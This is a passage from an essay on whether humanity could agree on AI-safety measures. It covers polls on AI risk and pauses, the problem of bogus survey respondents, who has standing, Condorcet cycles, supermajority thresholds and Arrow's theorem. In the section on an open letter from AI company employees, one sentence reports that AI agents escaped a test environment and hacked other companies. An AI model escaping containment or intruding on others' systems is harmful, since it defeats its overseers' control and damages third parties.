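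One reader replied that the world could still improve "in ways that would please almost everyone", such as by saving someone who is dying of cancer. Some wishes, such as the wish to dominate others, may be impossible to satisfy for everyone, but an AI could still do the good things that are possible. Another reader said that an AI need not share everyone's values perfectly as long as its alignment ruled out horrible results such as extinction. He didn't mind that the United States government failed to reflect all his values, but he would object if it decided to kill him.

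Miller accepted the first reader's point in principle but doubted that it helps much in practice, because so many issues have become politically polarised. He said that governments don't spend much on research into extending life, and that billions of people believe death is natural and good. These people might regard an AI that invented regenerative medicine as evil.

This seems too pessimistic. Governments neglect many things that few voters oppose, because money is limited and other causes have better lobbyists. Many people who call death natural also take antibiotics and would accept treatment for cancer. Miller himself says that most people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. But he is right that broad agreement can break down when people try to turn it into detailed policy. Nearly everyone may want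 a cure for cancer without agreeing on who should pay for it or how much risk from AI to accept to get it sooner.

Miller also mentions groups that want humanity to go extinct. These groups would rank any intervention that makes extinction less likely as a change for the worse. If a sparse autoencoder helped to prevent an AI catastrophe, it would fail a strict Pareto test based on preferences, even if it cost nothing and harmed nobody. This objection is broader than Cederborg's argument about powerful AI systems, because it applies to every intervention that achieves the field's main purpose.

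Unanimity therefore fails as a requirement, as does the strict Pareto test when it counts every preference a person has, but near-universal benefit remains a usable standard. If eight people out of 8.3 billion object, unanimity is lost, but 99.9999999 per cent of people may still gain. Even if one person in a thousand resembled Bob and counted every good intervention as a loss, 99.9 per cent could still gain. A particular intervention may fail the standard because it harms too many people, as a long halt might harm the old and the sick, but that depends on its effects on them. Dalrymple asks, in the list, for processes "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements. Cederborg's two objectors don't make that goal meaningless, although how to measure closeness remains an open question.

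Giving up the veto removes a protection. In the earlier example of an intervention that killed 80 million people, a veto would have let any one of them stop it. Rights could provide much of the same protection with fewer drawbacks. A right not to be killed would let those people block the intervention, but it wouldn't let Bob block one because Dave goes unpunished.

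## How much do people agree about AI risk and its remedies?

More people think AI is dangerous than want to stop developing it. Nobody knows what share of humanity would accept a given AI-safety intervention, but recent polls suggest that support depends heavily on how much the intervention restricts AI. Large majorities of Americans support safety standards, while only about half of people in several rich countries want a pause in AI development.

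### Concern about AI around the world

In 2026, Pew Research Center asked people in 37 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in the median country, 37 per cent were more concerned and 41 per cent felt both equally. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Pew surveyed 42,151 adults outside the United States between February and May (*Who has heard or read a lot about AI*, Pew Research Center, 2026) and polled Americans separately. Of the 3,488 Americans who answered in June, 52 per cent were more concerned, 37 per cent felt both equally and 9 per cent were more excited.

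These answers don't show what people are concerned about. A translator who expects to lose her job and a programmer who expects human extinction would both count as concerned. Job losses are a common worry, since in 34 of the 37 countries more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it.

Concern is somewhat more common in rich countries. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 40 per cent of people in high-income countries were more concerned than excited about AI, against 31 per cent in middle-income ones. People in middle-income countries were also more often unsure what AI would do to jobs, perhaps because many had heard little about it. Only 4 per cent of Bangladeshis had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53 per cent of Singaporeans. But people don't necessarily become more worried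 as they learn more. Among Germans who had heard a lot about AI, 26 per cent were mainly concerned, compared with 41 per cent of those who had heard little or nothing.

Gallup's results seem much more positive than Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and someone can feel positive about a technology without being excited by it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes excitement and nervousness as nearly equal worldwide and often felt by the same person.

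Gallup and Pew both find that Western countries are among the more worried. GZERO Media (2026) describes a similar pattern in a June poll that asked whether AI would make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians gave the most negative answers on balance, while Nigerians gave the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. American fears about AI are therefore probably not universal.

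Even the Pew survey does not represent all of humanity. It omits China, which has about 17 per cent of the world's people, and includes no low-income country. Its medians also give Sweden the same weight as India, which has well over a hundred times as many people. Gallup is now asking about AI in more than 140 countries, but Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question that is easy to understand in one country may confuse people in another.

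### A small sample of the whole world

Every other month, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that consults the public about AI, puts questions to a sample meant to represent the whole world. These Global Dialogues use an online tool that also collects people's reasons. The seven rounds in 2025 involved more than 6,000 people across 70 countries, according to the project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Its *Built on Shared Knowledge* covers the eighth round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries answered questions about how to share the wealth that AI creates.

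The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that, in a round about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, nearly half of the participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. Most placed the main responsibility on the companies that build the agents. Even a mild form of regulation therefore did not have majority support, although some of the other participants may have thought the rules for ordinary apps were already strict enough.

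A sample of this size can give a rough picture of the world but is too small to show much about individual countries. If 1,041 people exactly matched the world's population, about 180 would be Indian, 44 American and probably none Uruguayan. The method also misses the roughly one quarter of humanity who never go online, most of whom are poor. Their interests may differ from those of other people in the same country, so a larger online sample wouldn't make up for their absence.

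### Is the risk or the remedy more widely accepted?

Most polls about a pause or ban come from rich countries. In September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain) for Politico. In each country, 55 to 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a summary in Ukrainian. Given a choice, fewer people (45 to 51 per cent) preferred a pause, while 31 to 40 per cent preferred to continue development for the sake of significant benefits.

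The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of 2,064 American adults saw at least a moderate risk from AI, while 48 per cent wanted to pause its development, 31 per cent wanted development to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. So at least 15 per cent saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't choose a pause. Their answers could be consistent, since someone who sees a risk might also expect China to ignore a pause, or hope that AI will cure her father's cancer. "Moderate" is also vague, and one person could use it for a risk of 1 per cent and another for a risk of 30 per cent.

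Agreement is wider when the remedy is milder. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Some people may want standards because they worry about fraud or bad medical advice rather than extinction.

Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. When asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66 per cent chose standards and 21 per cent chose the ban, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. But when the only options were a temporary ban and no rules, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no rules.

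The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to limit superintelligence, ran the best-known poll on the subject, surveying 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it was proved safe, and that only 5 per cent supported the current fast, unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64 per cent into 30 per cent of respondents who thought nobody should ever build it and 34 per cent who would accept it once it was shown to be safe and controllable. Both groups could support a halt today, but they would disagree about whether it should ever end.

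In the same survey, the Future of Life Institute found that nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proved safe. At least a third must therefore have supported both. That makes sense if they want a pause first and slow development later, but some may have agreed with anything that sounded careful.

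The table compares American support for remedies of different strength.

| What people supported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 78% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| No superhuman AI, at least until proved safe | 64% | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 |
| A pause over further development | 48% | Politico, September 2026, in The Blaze |
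| No superhuman AI, ever | 30% | Future of Life Institute, in Transformer |
| A ban on more powerful systems over safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |

The polls' questions differ too much for exact comparisons, but support generally falls as the remedy becomes stricter. Two of the four pollsters' sponsors want more regulation, which is a reason for some suspicion, but news organisations with no such aim have found much the same. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping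 AI under human control, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Few people would oppose that aim, and supporting it doesn't commit anyone to a particular law.

More people accept that AI poses a risk than accept a pause, and even more accept modest precautions. An intervention can be popular among people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, provided it places little burden on them.

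A global remedy also needs someone to run it. In 2026, Pew Research Center asked people in 12 mostly middle-income countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively (*Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026). A median of 43 per cent trusted China, 35 per cent trusted the United States and 34 per cent trusted the European Union. A year earlier, in a different set of 25 countries, people tended to trust the European Union most and China least. A treaty that put any one of them in charge would probably start without the trust of most people in many countries.

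Rivalry between countries also causes disagreement. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of the Politico poll, majorities in several countries would accept falling behind others if it meant developing AI more safely. But nearly half of Donald Trump's voters thought the United States must not fall behind, even at some risk. If enough people in a leading country feel this way, its government may refuse a pause that most people elsewhere would accept.

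### How bad do people think extinction would be?

People might agree about remedies if they valued the same outcomes equally. The philosopher Stefan Schubert and the psychologists Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested part of this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a series of studies with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants generally thought that people should try to prevent human extinction. They also compared three outcomes:

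- no catastrophe happens;
- a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people;
- a catastrophe kills everyone.

Most people rank these outcomes from best to worst in that order, but they can disagree about whether the greater difference is between the first and second or between the second and third. Someone who counts immediate deaths should choose the first difference. With 8.3 billion people alive, about 6.6 billion more would die in the second outcome than in the first, and only 1.7 billion more in the third than in the second. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future should choose the second difference, because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild, while extinction would leave no one to do so.

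Only about 23 per cent of British participants chose the second difference. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they described the future that humanity would lose as extremely good. Many more people therefore think extinction is terrible than think it is uniquely terrible, and how many hold the second view depends heavily on what they have in mind when they answer.

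People who give weight to future generations may accept more burdensome interventions than people who don't, but the studies don't show whether either group would support a halt to AI. Participants compared outcomes without being told how likely the outcomes were or what people would have to give up to prevent them. A person who counts only immediate deaths could still support a halt if she thought AI was likely to kill everyone.

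*The Moral Machine experiment* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2018) covered far more of the world. Website visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes failed, for example two children or three elderly people.

On average, people everywhere preferred to save humans rather than animals, more people rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. But the strength of these preferences varied. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters:

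- a *Western* cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an *Eastern* cluster, with countries such as Japan and Indonesia, where the preference for saving the young was weaker;
- a *Southern* cluster, with much of Latin America, where the preference for saving humans over pets was weaker.

A policy that favoured the young, as a long halt to AI might, could therefore seem fairer in France than in Japan. This is a guess, because a driver who must choose between two victims faces a very different question from a government that imposes a delay on everyone. Visitors to the website were also volunteers, disproportionately young men, and couldn't refuse to choose. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people choose to treat the potential victims equally, most did. So part of the apparent disagreement between countries may be about how to answer a question that many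 people would rather reject.

Country averages also hide disagreement within each country. If 60 per cent of Japanese participants and 75 per cent of French participants chose to save a child, both countries would have the same majority view, but 40 per cent of the Japanese participants would disagree with it.

### Could a poll detect 99 per cent agreement?

None of these polls comes near 99 per cent agreement on an intervention. Even if one did, it would be hard to know whether the figure was accurate, because some people misread questions, click at random or give absurd answers for fun. In a 2013 Public Policy Polling survey, 4 per cent of American voters said that shape-shifting reptiles controlled the world.

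For Pew's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Courtney Kennedy and colleagues checked more than 60,000 online interviews for signs of bogus respondents, such as nonsensical answers to open questions. About 4 to 7 per cent of respondents were bogus in opt-in polls, which people could choose to join, compared with about 1 per cent in panels recruited from random home addresses. In a later Pew experiment with an opt-in poll, 12 per cent of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

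A few bogus respondents make little difference when 64 per cent of people support something, but they matter a great deal near unanimity. Let s be the share of genuine respondents who agree and b the share of respondents who are bogus. If bogus respondents choose yes or no at random, a poll will on average show

(1 − b) × s + b/2.

Suppose a poll shows 97 per cent agreement, and bogus respondents are split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing. If 1 per cent of respondents are bogus, genuine agreement is about 97.5 per cent, which would mean about 210 million real dissenters among all 8.3 billion people. If 5 per cent are bogus, genuine agreement is about 99.5 per cent, which would mean about 44 million.

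Asking more people doesn't help, because the share of bogus respondents stays the same. Kennedy and colleagues found that these respondents were especially likely to give positive answers, such as approving of whatever the question mentioned, rather than answering at random. In a poll about a popular safety law, they could make agreement look wider than it is.

A careful panel with follow-up interviews could reduce these errors, but an ordinary poll can't establish 99 per cent agreement. Even if 99 per cent of humanity did agree, 83 million people, about the population of Germany, would not.

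### What AI companies' employees signed

People can answer a poll without committing to anything, so public commitments may be better evidence of what they are willing to support. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. One copy of the letter has 1,171 signatories, and there were 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

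The signatories agreed on less than the headlines suggested. They asked for the ability to slow down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down now. The blogger Zvi, who supports the letter, praises this wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because it let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to act. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, called the current situation a "deadly race". Another, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

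As companies, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter's aim. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply, although employees of both had signed it (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The signatures aren't evidence that most AI researchers agree, because nobody knows how many read the letter and chose not to sign. Some may also have held back from signing for fear of annoying their employers.

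Others in the industry reject a slowdown. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), Amodei repeated his call for one at a San Francisco conference in September, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised developers to "run as fast as you can". Nvidia sells the chips AI companies use, so it would probably lose money if they slowed down. But the companies calling for a slowdown also have a commercial interest, since shared limits might make it harder for new competitors to catch up.

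Competition can also keep companies racing even when they would all rather slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma. A company's decision to keep racing is therefore weak evidence that its employees think racing is good.

### What governments sign and vote for

Governments' commitments are even harder to interpret, because a government can refuse to sign a statement for reasons largely unrelated to AI risk. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, but their objections were rather different. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained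 that the statement contained too little on global governance and national security.

A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and Britain, endorsed another declaration. In a sense this is growing agreement, but neither text created binding obligations, so a government could sign either without accepting a halt, an audit or even a safety test. The New Delhi declaration is better evidence that governments want to be seen cooperating than that they agree on a remedy.

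In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an international scientific panel on AI. Governments then disagreed about appointing its 40 members, whose terms began in February 2026. According to the United Nations, the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Uruguay's representative, who spoke for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called for a vote.

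That is 98 per cent support among countries that voted for or against, but only 61 per cent of the Assembly's 193 members, because 72 didn't take part. Their absence could mean indifference, a missing delegate or a wish to avoid offending somebody. The votes against may also be weak evidence of what governments think about AI. According to the United Nations, in the 2025 meeting where members discussed the panel, the United States also cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. A government that often objects to UN projects would probably have voted against some AI panels whatever it thought of AI's dangers.

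Governments don't always share their citizens' views. Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, while most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans hold this view. A treaty to slow AI development could therefore fail because the president refused to sign it, even if most Americans supported it.

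## How many people, and which people, make a consensus?

Anyone who claims a consensus must say who belongs to the group and how wide the agreement has to be. Suppose a campaigner says that humanity wants a halt to AI development. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three problems that she would have to solve:

- *standing*: whose views count;
- *measurement*: how to find out what each of them thinks;
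- *aggregation*: how to combine their answers into one.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that society as a whole has no single view for an AI system to discover and follow, because different solutions to these problems produce different views. This objection also applies to the campaigner's claim about humanity.

### Who has standing?

About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Suppose 70 per cent of everyone older supports a halt, and a consensus requires two-thirds. If children have no standing, there is a consensus. If children have standing but only an explicit yes counts as agreement, support from older people comes to 52.5 per cent of humanity, so there is no consensus unless enough children also say yes. If parents voted for their children and thought like other adults, the figure would stay near 70 per cent. Baum suggests that excluding children may not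 matter much if their parents have standing, though he notes that young people's values can differ from their elders'. A ten-year halt would also serve a healthy child better than her grandfather, who is less likely to outlive it.

Some adults can't express a view either, for example because of severe dementia. They make little difference under a two-thirds rule, but a 99 per cent rule allows only 83 million people to withhold agreement. Counting 20 million such patients as dissenters would use up about a quarter of that allowance.

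Future people are a much harder case. If 10<sup>16</sup> of them had one vote each, everyone now alive would have less than a millionth of the total. Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet, so a proxy would have to vote for them, and that proxy would decide everything. Giving the proxy a fixed 20 per cent of the vote would avoid this, but the proxy alone could still block any consensus that required more than 80 per cent.

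Who has standing now may also determine whether some beings ever exist. Baum gives the example of posthumans, people changed so much by technology that they are no longer human. If only humans have a say and most of them dislike the idea of posthumans, posthumans may never exist and so could never object.

Animals can't answer a questionnaire. Researchers can watch their behaviour or scan their brains, but they still have to guess what a cow would think of a policy. Whether to include animals matters nonetheless. Baum imagines robots that run factory farms and learn their values only from humans, who might continue or worsen the cruelty. Robots that also took account of the livestock might treat the animals better, or conclude that they should free the animals. Sufficiently advanced AI systems might deserve standing too, but their owner could make billions of copies and outvote everyone else.

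It seems sensible to count more beings when we ask who benefits from an intervention than when we ask who agrees to it. A baby, a cow or a person born in 2100 can gain or lose from an intervention, so there is a good case for counting them when we ask who benefits. But none of them can agree to it, so a consensus could be limited to people who can express a view, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the intervention is good for the others.

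### Nobody can vote on who votes

Voting can't settle these questions by itself, because someone must first choose who votes. Suppose a village of 60 adults and 40 teenagers must decide whether teenagers can vote. The adults oppose it by 35 to 25, and all the teenagers support it. The proposal fails if only adults vote, but passes by 65 to 35 if everyone does. Each electorate votes to keep itself as it is, so the result depends on who chose the electorate.

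Electorates sometimes expand. Baum points out that women in several countries first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them, but somebody had already decided that men would vote on the question.

Excluding people raises similar problems. Gabriel asks whether an AI that learns values from human behaviour should ignore sociopaths or fundamentalists. Someone would have to decide who belongs to these groups, and Baum notes that ideas about madness have changed enormously over time. If 80 per cent of people support a halt and its organisers dismiss three-quarters of the opponents as unreasonable, support among those still counted rises to 94 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

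Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that an AI that followed the values of everyone now alive would give a dictator a reason to kill people who disagree with him. Past genocides would already skew a worldwide vote today, since Indigenous peoples would have more say if colonisers had not killed so many of them. A rule against such manipulation has to come from a separate moral standard, such as rights, because the manipulation changes society's combined values.

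The same difficulty applies to the size of the required majority. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule would defeat it in a vote held under the rule itself. Suppose 60 of 100 countries prefer a two-thirds rule to simple majority rule. Those 60 would have enough votes to replace simple majority rule, but the other 40 would have too few to replace the two-thirds rule. Unanimity is even harder to remove, because a single country that wants to keep its veto can block the change. A strict rule's survival is therefore poor evidence that people support it.

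### Finding out what people think

Even people with standing may not have a single, fixed view to report. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present, in which annual discount rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. At −6 per cent, saving 1,000 lives in fifty years is worth as much as saving about 22,000 today, while at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Some of the variation is because people treat money and health differently, but Baum thinks much of it comes from how researchers measured people's preferences.

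Polls on AI have the same problem. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban was 21 or 63 per cent, depending on the alternative offered. Both figures may be accurate, but a campaigner could quote whichever supported their case.

People's actions can also conflict with what they say. In Baum's example, an environmentalist drives fast although she believes people should drive slowly to save energy. Someone might likewise tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then pay for the newest chatbot. It isn't obvious whether such people's words or actions reflect their real views. They may be weak-willed, or they may reasonably want a rule that binds everyone but see no point in holding back alone.

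One safeguard would be to choose several wordings in advance and require support under all of them. The ban would probably fail this test, and independent safety standards might pass.

### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose we have settled who votes and what each person wants. Three equally large groups must choose between a halt, compulsory outside audits and no new rules:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
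|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious voters | Halt | Audits | No new rules |
| Pragmatists | Audits | No new rules | Halt |
| Small AI companies | No new rules | Halt | Audits |

The small companies worry that only their large rivals could afford the audits, and they would rather see everyone stop. Each group's ranking makes sense, but the majorities don't fit together:

- cautious voters and small companies prefer a halt to audits;
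- cautious voters and pragmatists prefer audits to no new rules;
- pragmatists and small companies prefer no new rules to a halt.

Whichever option wins, two-thirds of voters would have preferred a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. They give great power to whoever sets the order of the votes. A chairman who wants a halt can first have people choose between audits and no new rules, then put the winner, audits, against a halt. A chairman who wants audits can start with a halt against no new rules, then put the winner, no new rules, against audits.

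Asking only whether each intervention beats the existing situation doesn't remove the cycle, because the existing situation then determines the outcome, as the chairman did before. If there are no new rules now, audits pass and a halt fails. If audits are already compulsory, a halt passes. If a halt is already in force, a two-thirds majority would abandon it for no rules at all.

### How high a threshold prevents cycles?

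A *supermajority* rule, which requires more than half of the votes by some margin, can prevent cycles if the margin is large enough. In a cycle through m options, option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and so on until option m beats option 1.

1. The cycle has m steps.
2. A voter with a consistent ranking can support at most m − 1 of them, because supporting all m would mean preferring option 1 to itself.
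3. With n voters, the m steps together receive at most n(m − 1) votes.
4. At least one step therefore has the support of no more than (m − 1)/m of the voters.
5. If the rule requires a larger share than that, this step fails and there is no cycle.

Preventing shorter cycles takes a smaller share. Any share above (k − 1)/k is enough to prevent a cycle of k steps.

No lower threshold would work for all possible rankings. MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, describes m equal groups ranking m options, with each group's ranking starting one place further along the same list, as in the table above. Every option then beats the next, and the last beats the first, with exactly (m − 1)/m of the votes. So with three options, a two-thirds threshold still allows a cycle, and a safe rule must require more than two-thirds.

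With ten interventions, the threshold must therefore be above 90 per cent to rule out cycles. If governments can adopt any combination of the ten, there are 1,024 possible packages, and the threshold must be above 99.9 per cent. There are more options still because a halt can last for any number of days. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) point out in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that, without some limit on what people may prefer, only a 100 per cent rule excludes all cycles.

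The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved a more general result, which *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) extends. A winning coalition is a group of voters large or powerful enough to get its way. A rule avoids cycles, whatever people's rankings, only if there are fewer options than the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. If 91 of 100 countries must agree, each winning coalition can leave out nine countries. It takes 12 such coalitions to leave out every country at least once, so the rule avoids cycles with up to 11 options.

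If one country has a veto, every winning coalition must include it, so cycles can't occur however many options there are. A dictator's decisions don't produce cycles either, so a rule that avoids cycles isn't necessarily fair.

### What a high threshold costs

A strict rule avoids cycles by approving fewer things. The table applies different thresholds to the six American poll results compared earlier.

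| Share required | Options it can handle without cycles | Remedies that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| More than 66.7% | 3 | 2 of 6 |
| More than 80% | 5 | 1 of 6 |
| More than 90% | 10 | None |

A rule strict enough to choose safely among ten interventions would not have approved even independent safety standards, the most popular of the six. Support might grow after a long public debate, and people in other countries might answer differently. But if no intervention passes, the existing situation continues, even if few people like it.

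Such a rule also guards against majority cycles, though these may be rare. Simple majorities can't cycle if everyone's opinions lie along a single line. Suppose five people want halts of zero, one, two, five and ten years, and each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. A two-year halt then beats every alternative, because the person in the middle and everyone on one side of her prefer it. The economist Duncan Black proved a general version of this in 1948.

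Real interventions differ in more than one way. For a halt, governments must decide how long it lasts, who enforces it and who pays for it, and Black's result no longer holds when people disagree about all three.

### The 64 per cent rule

Caplin and Nalebuff showed that a threshold of 64 per cent is enough to eliminate cycles, however many options there are, if people's attitudes are sufficiently similar. In rough terms, two conditions must hold:

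- *individual preferences*: each person has an ideal policy and likes others less the further they are from it;
- *the spread of opinion*: people's ideals cluster around one centre and thin out away from it, without forming separate camps.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later extended the result to a wider range of cases and showed that no alternative can get 64 per cent of the vote against the average voter's favourite policy.

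The figure comes from geometry. Imagine everyone's ideal policy as a point in a solid shape without dents or holes, with the points spread evenly. An alternative can win over only people on its own side of the average. If the shape has n dimensions, a straight cut through its centre of mass can't leave more than

1 − (n/(n + 1))<sup>n</sup>

of the points on one side. This is 50 per cent for one dimension, about 56 per cent for two and 58 per cent for three, and it never exceeds 63.2 per cent.

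It is hard to say whether opinion on AI meets these conditions, because most polls count the supporters of a few policies and don't map the whole range of views. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives some hope, since most Americans favoured slow, regulated development and very few favoured the current fast development. This could indicate one large cluster of opinion with fewer people at the edges.

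But an American might most want a worldwide halt and still prefer no halt to one in the United States alone, because a national halt would let China take the lead. If a national halt lies between a worldwide halt and none, this person likes the middle option least, which breaks the condition on individual preferences. Opinion could also split into camps, such as people who expect extinction and people who expect cures for their illnesses. In the earlier example with three equal camps, each winner had two-thirds of the vote, so a 64 per cent rule would not have prevented the cycle.

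So the 64 per cent rule seems better for choosing how strict an audit should be than for ranking a long list of very different interventions.

### Arrow's theorem

Could a cleverer method combine people's rankings without cycles or a very high threshold? The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method has some defect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he listed conditions that we might want a method to satisfy:

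- *Unrestricted domain*: it works for any combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: it always ranks all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences the group's ranking must always follow.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.

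If there are at least three options and more than one person, no method satisfies all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting can produce cycles, so it fails social ordering, but it satisfies the other four.

A points system never produces a cycle but violates independence. Suppose five experts rank audits, a halt and a tax on computing power, giving two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three rank audits first, the halt second and the tax third. Two rank the halt first, the tax second and audits third. The halt wins with seven points, ahead of audits with six and the tax with two. If we remove the tax and give one point for a first choice, audits win three to two. Every expert thinks the tax is worse than the halt, yet its presence decides whether audits or the halt comes first. Someone compiling a list of interventions to be ranked by points could therefore help a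 favourite win by adding a weaker version of it.

Arrow's theorem shows only that each method will fail for some possible set of rankings, which may be rare in practice. The Stanford entry mentions writers who follow the political scientist William Riker in concluding that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, which overstates the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting satisfies all the conditions. It also covers only methods that use just the order in which people rank the options. Arrow thought it made no sense to add up the strength of different people's preferences.

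If we can compare the strength of people's preferences, a consensus could take it into account. Yudkowsky wrote of CEV that a strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak one held by 60 per cent. This would happen if the minority cared more than six times as much. But Baum notes that some people treat certain values as sacred and won't trade them for anything. If one person thinks that nobody may ever scan private messages and another thinks that governments must do whatever prevents a massacre, both preferences seem to have infinite strength. People also have a reason to exaggerate if stronger preferences count for more.

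Arrow's problem can arise within one person too. A woman who cares about safety, privacy and prosperity may rank a halt, audits and no new rules differently by each value, in the same three orders as the three groups did. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik call combining moral values *moral aggregation* and combining people's views *social aggregation*. They argue that AI alignment work tends to use social aggregation to deal with moral uncertainty, often implicitly. A vote showing that most people put safety above privacy wouldn't establish that they were right to do so.

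### Ranking only what people agree on

Arrow's social ordering condition is probably the easiest to give up, since we rarely need a complete ranking. Korinek and Balwit propose that AI systems follow only the comparisons society agrees on. If everyone thinks A is better than B and C, but people disagree about B and C, the result is a *partial ordering* that puts A first and doesn't rank B against C. To rank more options, Korinek and Balwit would relax the standard to near-universal agreement.

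The economist Amartya Sen has long defended partial rankings. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he observes that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the highest in the world. Similarly, governments could agree that audits are better than doing nothing without agreeing on an ideal AI policy.

The table gives an invented example in which a comparison counts if at least 95 per cent of people agree.

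| Comparison | Share who prefer the first option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research or no new measures | 97% | Research ranks higher |
| Audits or no new measures | 96% | Audits rank higher |
| Safety research or audits | 55% | Unranked |
| Halt or no new measures | 60% | Unranked |
| Halt or audits | 40% | Unranked |

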